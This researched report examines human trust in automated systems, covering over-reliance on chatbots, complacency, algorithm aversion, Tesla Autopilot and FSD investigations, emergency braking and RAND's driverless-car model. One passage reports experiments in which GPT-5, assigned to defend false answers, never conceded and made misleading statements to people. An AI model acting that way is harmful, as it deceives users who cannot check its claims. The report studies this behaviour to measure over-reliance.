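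All this happened in one experiment on a trivial task, and nobody told participants that the assistant had changed. The publicity around a new chatbot might prompt people to try again. But Biswas and colleagues cite research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. If people hold a failure against a different system, they could easily hold it against a new version of the same one. None of these experiments followed people who had given up on a real product and later had the chance to use a much better version, so they don't show how long such distrust lasts.

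### Complacency

A supervisor can know quite well how often a system fails and still stop checking it. Psychologists call this complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines as monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that failures get through. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence. Participants who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks were poor at catching failures when its reliability stayed constant, but not when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very well at every level of reliability. Complacency therefore seems to occur when several tasks compete for people's attention and they neglect the one that appears to need it least.

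People monitor a system less carefully when it fails less often. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the work by hand. Someone who oversees 20 tasks a day is reminded to pay attention about once a day if the system fails once in 20 tasks, but only about once a year if it fails once in 5,000. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

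As an AI system improves, it is sensible to check it somewhat less, because each check finds fewer errors. But a supervisor may cut back by more than the improvement justifies. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a person and an AI system who look for hazards side by side. The pair fails only if both miss the same hazard, so if their misses are unrelated, a person who catches 80% of hazards and a system that catches 60% together miss 8%.

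The same multiplication shows how complacency can cancel out an improvement. If a system makes an error in 10% of tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, 2% of tasks go wrong. If a new version makes errors in only 4% of tasks and she still catches 80% of them, 0.8% of tasks go wrong. But if she becomes complacent and catches only half, 2% of tasks go wrong again, and if she catches fewer than half, the new version produces worse results than the old one.

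### Fluent answers and the loss of "I don't know"

Chatbot users often can't independently check an answer and judge it by how it reads. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people confuse polish with reliability because language models present invented facts in the same confident prose as true ones. The experiments by Jones and colleagues offer some support. Students abandoned a correct answer 42% of the time after a conversation with the assistant, compared with 17% after a one-line hint that recommended the same wrong answer. Assistants that opened with flattery also persuaded more people, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

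Access to AI advice can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise decline. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, which they could decline to answer. Some participants could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%.

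A later experiment with 843 people added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
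| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points when no money was at stake. Of those points, 17 came from people giving up correct answers, and 30 came from people wrongly answering questions they would otherwise have left unanswered. Counting only the lost correct answers would therefore have missed almost two-thirds of the increase.

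Putting money at stake helped a little. People consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and overruled it more often. Even so, those with access to AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the results were similar.

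Access to AI also made people more confident in their answers. In the experiment that measured this, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, although those with AI got only 10% of the questions right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that, and many had probably found chatbots right about most things. The researchers chose questions on which their model would fail. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these questions correctly, though all failed on the hardest one. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct. If they do, people with a good model would mostly gain, but they would lose on questions that neither they nor the model could answer, where declining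 is the only good response.

### Algorithm aversion

People may trust a system too little after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises the finding: people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In the 2015 experiments, participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

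One explanation is that people expect machines to be flawless. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* calls this the "perfect automation" schema and links it to a tendency to underestimate automation that is good but imperfect. Someone who expects a calculator's precision will take one wrong answer as a sign that the machine is broken, but will treat a colleague's error as an ordinary mistake.

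Later findings suggest that aversion to algorithms is far from universal. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers when both had been right only half the time. GPT-5's success in changing minds fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human advisers' success fell from 50% to 45%. GPT-5's larger drop fits the idea that people punish machines more than humans for errors. However, its mediocre record justified the loss of trust, and it was still at least as persuasive as the humans in the last conversation.

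Algorithm aversion also seems to conflict with slow updating, since one means reacting too much to errors and the other too little. *The Belief Update Gate* partly reconciles them. People usually didn't revise their estimate of the assistant at all, but they were slightly more likely to do so after a failure than after an equally surprising success. Whether people see the errors probably matters more. Participants in the 2015 experiments saw the model make errors, while chatbot users often never learn that an answer was wrong. People may therefore trust a technology whose failures are widely seen less than one that fails more often without anyone noticing.

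### Workers who don't want others to see them using AI

People sometimes reject AI advice for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to label 50 blurred images each. For each image, they chose a label, saw an AI recommendation, and could then switch to it. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would score their work, and the scores affected who got a second job at double the pay.

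When the specialist could see only the workers' accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases and got 79.1% of the images right. When the specialist could also see how often they switched, the figures were 26.2% and 76.4%. Workers also spent longer on their first answers in that case, but those answers were no more accurate.

A worker who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 85% of the time. Even in private, workers fell six percentage points short of that because they relied too little on the recommendations, and being watched lowered their accuracy by another 2.7 points. Concern about their image therefore accounts for almost a third of the total shortfall.

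Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a trait to highlight in public feedback on their profile. When they expected the feedback to reveal how much they had used AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. Telling workers the specialist knew about their strong track record made no difference.

The workers' fear of being judged for relying on AI was reasonable. Almog later asked some of them to rate one another, with part of their pay depending on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. They marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one image wrong. A worker who expects to be marked down may trust the AI and still overrule it, so telling her how accurate it is won't help much. Her employer would have to stop penalising its use. However, the job in the study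 lasted only half an hour, and attitudes may differ in companies that press their staff to use AI, where the same worry about how they look could lead them to rely on it too much.

### Whether better AI cures over-reliance

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI will remain a problem even as AI makes fewer mistakes. As systems improve, their output becomes more convincing, so the remaining errors are harder to detect. People will still have to oversee the systems for legal and social reasons, so they will still need to find those errors.

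Some results from Jones and colleagues support this. When they assigned GPT-4.5 to defend a false answer, it conceded in 4.6% of conversations on the questions they later used with GPT-5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, and it made misleading statements more often when defending falsehoods. Because both models were following instructions to persuade, these results are stronger evidence about their skill in argument than about honest mistakes.

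More worryingly, people rely on their own knowledge to tell true AI advice from false. Among people who were 90% sure of their first answer, AI advice was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was true than when it was false, compared with about one point among those who were 50% sure. As people ask AI harder questions, they will recognise fewer of its errors.

But errors that are harder to spot don't necessarily do more total harm. If a new version makes errors in only 1% of tasks, the supervisor who let 2% go wrong will get better results even if she stops checking. Complacency can cancel out an improvement only while the new system's error rate is higher than the old rate of uncaught errors. This assumes that the new errors are no more serious than the old ones, which may not be true if the system now handles more dangerous work or repeats the same mistake for millions of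 users.

The experiments also give some reason for optimism, since Holland and Neyedli's participants did better with a more reliable assistant even though their trust was badly calibrated. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that more reliable aids lead to more accurate decisions, and that an aid may do more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models consists mostly of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good ways to measure over-reliance. That is a good reason to measure it, but how much harm it causes is still unknown.

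As a system improves, distrusting it also does more harm. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of a system's wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, then in every thousand answers she rejects 80 wrong ones and 18 correct ones. If it is right 99% of the time, she rejects 8 wrong ones and about 20 correct ones. Although she is as careful as before, her checking now does more harm than good unless her own answers are usually right when she overrules the system.

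## Driver assistance: lapsed supervision and rejected safety features

A driver supervising a Level 2 system may have only a second or two to catch its mistakes. The same driver may have switched off her car's lane warning because it beeped too often. Drivers can therefore trust one system too much and another too little in the same car, and regulators and insurers have been trying to measure the results for about a decade.

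### How a Level 2 system divides the work

Tesla's Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The newer Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles junctions and traffic lights, but it is still a Level 2 system. The driver remains responsible for the car at all times, including for obeying traffic law, according to *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

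With such a system, most crashes require two failures: the system makes a dangerous error, and the driver doesn't correct it. Suppose that every uncorrected error causes a crash, and that a person driving without the system would crash once in 500,000 miles, which is close to the US average for crashes that the police record. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, the sums look like this:

| Miles between dangerous errors | How often the driver meets one | Share she must catch to match driving alone |
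|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Once a month | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | Every ten months | 98% |
| 100,000 | Every eight years | 80% |
| 500,000 | Every 42 years | 0% |

When the system improves tenfold, from one error in 1,000 miles to one in 10,000, the driver must still catch at least 98% of its errors, but the errors that remind her it is fallible now come ten months apart. Complacency makes the middle rows dangerous, because the system works well enough that she stops paying attention but still makes errors she needs to catch.

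Guy Mangiamele, who runs the car-testing firm AMCI, thinks FSD will get something wrong after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. His estimate is an impression and includes harmless mistakes, so we can't use it to place FSD in the table.

Supervision can also fail because the driver is confused about what the car is doing. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, had used FSD for years when he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing the system was on. His car veered into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. If FSD was off, a count of crashes with FSD engaged would exclude his, even though his habit of relying on it contributed.

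Carscoops also describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night and says her car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. Because of her poor night vision, she has more to gain from assistance than a driver with good eyesight, but she is also less able to notice when the system misses something.

### The Autopilot investigation

The most thorough official examination of lapsed supervision is NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed an investigation of about two million Teslas. The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 because it had too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash had nothing to do with the suspected defect. It sorted the other 467 into three categories:

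| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer | 111 |
| The car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on a wet surface | 145 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people, and NHTSA found that foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role in them. The agency blamed Autopilot's design. The system encouraged more confidence than its rivals because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, but its checks on driver attention were weak. NHTSA concluded that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

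In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings and show drivers more clearly which mode the car was in. When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another to find out whether the recall had worked.

None of this shows whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented, because the agency didn't compare the crashes with the number of miles people drove with the system on. If they drove one billion miles, 14 deaths would be a rate of 1.4 per 100 million miles, slightly above the US average of about 1.3. If they drove five billion, the rate would be about 0.3. Even these rates would be hard to interpret, because drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, and because 14 is a minimum count.

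The investigation is much better evidence about how Tesla should have designed Autopilot than about whether Autopilot is safer than unaided driving. In 211 crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to act. If closer monitoring had kept half of those drivers attentive, roughly 100 of the crashes would have been avoidable or less severe, whatever Autopilot's overall effect on safety.

### Whether Autosteer reduced crashes

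NHTSA once tried to measure Autopilot's overall effect on crashes. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. When the agency closed its investigation of Autopilot in January 2017, it announced that the number of crashes per mile that set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer.

It had counted 86 such crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data-analysis firm in Maryland, sued for the underlying data and received them in November 2018. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows that most of the cars had no exact record of their mileage at installation:

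| What the data recorded about mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings some time before and after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| A reading some time after only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Nothing, so treated as fitted from new | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

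A further 135 cars had other gaps in their records and hardly affect the result.

The zeros inflate the crash rate before installation. The 14,260 cars in the third row had been on the road before they got Autosteer, and 15 of them had crashed, but the agency counted those crashes without any of the miles. The last row adds three more crashes without mileage. Leaving out only these 18 crashes shrinks the reduction in the crash rate from 39% to about 22%.

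The second row is even less certain. Those cars drove about 59 million miles between the last reading before installation and the first one after it, and the agency ignored those miles. Without them, the crash rate in this group falls by 55% after installation. If half of the missing miles came before installation and half after, it falls by 30%. If all of them came before, the rate rises by 61%.

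Only the first row has complete mileage. Its crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59%, which is the opposite of the official finding. The 59% is not a firm estimate, because these cars make up only 13% of the total and had just 96 crashes. Allowing for chance alone, a standard calculation for counts that small puts the increase between about 4% and 140%.

The data also leave out cars that were wrecked and scrapped before they could receive Autosteer but include cars wrecked afterwards, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was and Autosteer look worse. Another bias makes Autosteer look better, because some of the earlier miles were driven without automatic braking or collision warnings, which Tesla switched on before Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp. acknowledges that it can't vouch for the data and points out that the agency could have compared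 these cars with identical models that never got Autopilot. Both calculations include all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on.

So the data can't support a 40% reduction or a 59% increase. Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Safety Claims About Tesla Autopilot’s Steering Feature* (2019) reports that by May 2018 the agency was calling its comparison "cursory" and saying that it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness. By then Tesla had cited the 40% figure in public, including after a driver died when his Model X hit a highway barrier on Autopilot. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, called the figure a "back of the envelope calculation" by an overworked agency and said it took on more significance than anyone intended. Tesla objected that the data behind the criticism covered only about 1% of the miles that its cars had by then driven on Autopilot. That was a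 fair point about the data's age, but it applied equally to the 40% figure.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

FSD takes on more of the driving, so it can fail in more ways. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations, covering about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In six of the crashes, a Tesla went through a red light, in some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action there. Other drivers complained that FSD had steered into oncoming lanes.

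Better driver monitoring might not prevent these crashes. NHTSA is asking whether FSD sometimes does something dangerous too abruptly for even an attentive driver to stop. A driver whose car is waiting at a red light has little reason to keep her foot over the brake, so if the car suddenly sets off, she may be in the junction before she reacts.

The agency is further along with an investigation into glare, fog and dust, which can obscure the view of the cameras FSD relies on. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD didn't detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an update to the detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine. It started work on that update in June 2024, the day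 after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. The agency believes Tesla may have under-reported such crashes because of limits in its data labelling.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the step that usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene. The agency also asked for the miles driven each month since July 2024 with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand. Those figures would let it calculate crash rates, which it did not do in its long Autopilot investigation.

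Reports of deaths have continued. Lambert (2026) reports that Stephen Field, 82, died in New Jersey when a Tesla failed to stop at a junction (*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*), and that Phillip Eastman died in another crash in the state when a Tesla crossed the central reservation (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two more fatal crashes, both involving Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported another three in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

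In all these cases, Tesla's reports to the agency list driver assistance as engaged. Carmakers must file a report if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a serious crash, so "engaged" doesn't mean the system caused it. After a Tesla crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

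Outsiders can rarely make that distinction because Tesla blacks out the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that the company has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total. He concedes that Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's, so the total is weak evidence of how safe the systems are.

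Courts have more evidence about each crash, but they decide who was responsible for it, not how a system affects overall safety. The Miami jury's verdict against Tesla over the death of Naibel Benavides Leon would make sense whether Autopilot raises or lowers the total number of deaths.

### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla has mileage data that no one else has, and it uses the data to argue that FSD is much safer than human driving. In early 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD engaged in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, chance has little effect on the rate, but it is hard to find a fair rate to compare it with.

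In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter in which two senators, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, set out four problems with Tesla's comparison:

- Tesla counts crashes in which its airbags went off, but compares them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder.
- It compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
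- It counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while the regulator uses 30 seconds.
- Its data arrive over a wireless connection, which a severe crash can destroy.

The dispute over how many seconds after a takeover a crash should still count is harder to settle than the senators suggest. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. If FSD steers into the wrong lane and the driver crashes after trying to recover for ten seconds, Tesla's five-second rule excludes the crash. The regulator's 30-second rule would include it, but would also include a crash that a driver caused herself well after taking over.

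Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that Reuters found Tesla's statistics to be inflated by a factor of three. If that applies to Tesla's claim of seven times fewer major collisions, the true figure would be about 2.3 times fewer, or a 57% reduction. Some of that advantage could come from newer cars and easier roads. The safety researcher Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the claims are too flawed to support any useful conclusion.

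Tesla acknowledges that its method relies on assumptions, such as estimates of how many crashes go unreported, that could raise or lower the national average. Its more detailed figures are also more modest. According to EVwire, the company reports that in 2025 FSD reduced major collisions by 45% on highways, 69% on main roads, 50% on urban roads and 40% on local streets. Those reductions would still be impressive, and separating the figures by road type removes one source of bias. However, drivers choose when to use FSD and take over when something worries them, so the system may still be driving the easier miles on each type of road.

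Even a fair comparison would measure FSD together with the person supervising it. If a driver hears that FSD has 50% fewer collisions and decides to read her messages, she removes the supervision that helped produce that figure.

Tesla has also compiled test results for European regulators. Tesla's *Article 39* reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions due to FSD. A system that crashed once every 260,000 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing the test without a crash. A typical American driver has a police-recorded crash about half as often, once every 520,000 miles. The engineers were also testing the car, so they were presumably paying closer attention than most owners would.

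Sceptics' evidence is weak too. In the Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026), seven former Tesla workers who had labelled driving videos said they had too little faith in FSD to ride in a car under its control. One explained that all of them had watched it go wrong. Their job gave them a close view of FSD's failures, but nobody can judge how rare failures are from watching the failures alone.

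As of December 2026, it is unclear whether supervised FSD makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. There is much better evidence that some drivers rely on it in situations where it fails, and that it doesn't always warn them in time.

### Slow adoption of automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does far less than Autopilot. It applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't braked. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017), by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, used police records to compare similar cars with and without the feature, a comparison the Autosteer study lacked. Cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle in front 50% less often, and had crashes of this kind with injuries 56% less often. People who pay extra for safety equipment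 may drive more carefully, though, which could account for some of the difference.

Cicchino estimated that equipping every American car with both features would have prevented nearly a million rear-end crashes in 2014. That figure overstates the harm caused by delay, because no policy could have put both features in every car by then.

A better estimate comes from 2016, when 20 carmakers promised IIHS and the regulator to fit AEB to at least 95% of their new vehicles. IIHS calculated at the time that the promise would make AEB standard three years sooner than regulation could, preventing 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. That is about 4,000 injuries for each year of delay. This estimate is so much lower because new cars take many years to replace old ones and because some buyers would have got AEB anyway.

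The carmakers had until 2023 to fit AEB to ordinary cars and until 2026 for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. They have met both targets, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the promise set a low standard. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current models do much better and can typically detect pedestrians too.

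A federal rule issued in 2024 requires far more: cars must avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, but the proposal is still open for comment and the 2029 date stands. NHTSA said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that automatic emergency braking had not progressed as much as expected, and that 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

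When the regulator adopted the rule, it expected to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. On that estimate, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries, spread over the years that the affected cars stay on the road.

The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that carmakers would meet the standard in 2029 if they had to, and would improve nothing until 2031 without that deadline. IIHS's tougher tests already give them a reason to improve. AEB can also brake hard for no reason, which may cause the car behind to crash, and a rushed system might do this more often. The regulator is asking for evidence on this risk.

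But its announcement included no estimate of how many people the delay would kill or injure, and the case for delay is hard to assess without that number. The test results it cites concern high speeds and poor light. They would justify more time to meet the requirements for those conditions, but are a weaker reason to postpone the rest of the rule.

### Lane warnings that drivers switch off

Drivers can also reject safety features they already have, which adds to the problem of carmakers' delays. In *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies – Are They Used?* (2018), Reagan and colleagues at IIHS checked the settings of 983 cars brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane warning or lane-keeping systems were on in only 51%.

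Lane warnings annoy people because most of them go off when there is no danger. A driver who moves over to give a cyclist room, or changes lanes on an empty road without indicating, gets the same warning as one who is falling asleep. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) rarely activates, so drivers have little reason to turn it off.

Lane departure warnings do seem to work. In *Effects of Lane Departure Warning on Police-Reported Crash Rates* (2018), Cicchino found that cars with them had 11% fewer of the crashes they are meant to prevent, such as those caused by drifting off the road or into oncoming traffic, and 21% fewer of those crashes with injuries. IIHS estimated that the warnings would have prevented about 85,000 crashes and 55,000 injuries in 2015 if every car had had them.

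Police reports don't record whether the warning was on, so those results include cars whose drivers had disabled it. If about half had done so, the warnings were roughly twice as effective in the cars that used them as the average across all equipped cars suggests. If every car had the warnings and half of drivers switched them off, the disabled warnings would have prevented roughly 85,000 crashes and 55,000 injuries a year, about as many as the active ones did. These figures are probably too high, since people who disable the warnings may be those who need them least. The actual numbers in 2015 were also far smaller, because few cars had the feature.

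For an individual driver, disabling the warning can still look sensible. If leaving it on in about 250 million cars would prevent 170,000 crashes a year, one car would avoid a crash about once in 1,500 years. With two needless beeps a day, its owner would hear about a million for each crash avoided. She could never learn from experience that the warning works, only that it is irritating. Disabling it isn't necessarily a mistake by her own reckoning, but some of the people who would be hurt are in other cars or on the pavement, and they would benefit from the warning without having to hear it.

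A better warning could change a driver's calculation, but only if she finds out about it. A driver who gave up on a bad early version may switch off the improved one the day she gets her next car. That would be premature distrust in the strict sense. The survey of settings can't show how common this is, because it didn't establish whether the owners' current warnings were any good.

### Why braking systems do better than partial automation

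Insurers' research has found much less benefit from Level 2 systems than from AEB. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, found in 2018 that Teslas with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer claims for damage to the car, but no significant change in injury claims or in claims for damage to other people's property. In 2024, the two institutes studied partial automation in Nissans and BMWs and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes.

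Both kinds of system are safest when the person and the machine each catch what the other misses. The important difference is whether the person or the machine drives. With AEB, the person drives while the machine monitors for collisions. Its monitoring doesn't lapse from boredom after 10,000 uneventful miles, and if it fails to brake, the driver is usually no worse off than in a car without it. A Level 2 system does the driving and relies on the person to supervise it, which people do badly when failures are rare. A driver who stops watching gives up a protection she would have had in an ordinary car.

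Partial automation also has fewer crashes left to prevent. Cars that have it nearly always have AEB and lane warnings too, so its measured benefit can include only crashes that those features would have missed. Drivers also tend to use older partial automation systems on highways, where there are already relatively few crashes per mile.

A real benefit could also be too small to detect in insurance data. Suppose drivers use a system for a fifth of their miles and it prevents a quarter of the crashes they would have had on those miles. If the crash risk without the system is the same on every mile, total crashes fall by only 5%, which a study could easily miss. A study could miss a moderate harm for the same reason. FSD should be easier to study because people can use it for most of a trip, but that also means the insurers' results for older highway systems may not apply to it.

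A carmaker could give up some convenience and use the same technology to step in only when the driver drifts or fails to brake, leaving her to steer. She would stay attentive because she would have to. She would also have less reason to buy the car, since people want FSD so that they can rest from driving. Carmakers sell Level 2 systems on the appeal of that rest, even though the driver has to keep supervising. A Level 4 car has to be safe without her supervision because she is allowed to rest.

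## Driverless cars: estimating what waiting costs

A Level 4 car has no human supervisor, so researchers can compare its crashes directly with those of the drivers it would replace. They can then estimate how many people die or get hurt because a country waits for better cars. RAND, a US research organisation, published the best-known estimate in 2017, three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public.

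### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model of US road deaths. The user chooses how fast driving will grow, how much safer ordinary cars will become, when driverless cars will arrive and how quickly they will spread. The user also chooses how safe driverless cars are at first and later, whether they lead people to drive more, and whether cars already on the road can be upgraded. The model takes these inputs as assumptions rather than predicting them, and estimates how many people would die each year with and without driverless cars.

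The two researchers used the model to compare admitting the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early admission saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions they tried, and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In many cases, the long-term difference was more than half a million lives.

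RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios in detail:

| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US driving by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

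On these assumptions, waiting costs 520,000 lives, or about 10,000 a year over half a century.

All 500 scenarios use the same model and differ only in their inputs, so a result that holds in all of them is less conclusive than it sounds. Kalra also had a personal connection to the industry through her husband, who had co-founded Nuro, a driverless car company, after working on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

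### Why waiting costs so much in the model

A rough version of the calculation helps to show which assumptions matter. Suppose that 52,000 people a year would die on US roads without driverless cars, a figure chosen to match RAND's total of 1.1 million. Let the cars' safety and their share of driving rise in straight lines between RAND's dates, and hold the share at 80% once it gets there. Waiting until 2040 then saves 560,000 lives, close to RAND's 580,000. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

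| Assumption changed | Lives saved by introducing early | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 million | 560,000 |
| Early cars become nearly perfect in 2040, not 2035 | 1.07 million | 560,000 |
| Early cars never get more than 10% safer than people | 120,000 | 560,000 |
| Nearly perfect cars are ready by 2030 without wide use | 1.09 million | 940,000 |
| Nearly perfect cars are ready by 2025 without wide use | 1.09 million | 1.12 million |

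Faster learning makes little direct difference. If the early cars take five years longer to become nearly perfect, they save only about 20,000 fewer lives, because few people use them in those years. Most of the gap arises because people replace their cars slowly, and waiting delays that process by 20 years.

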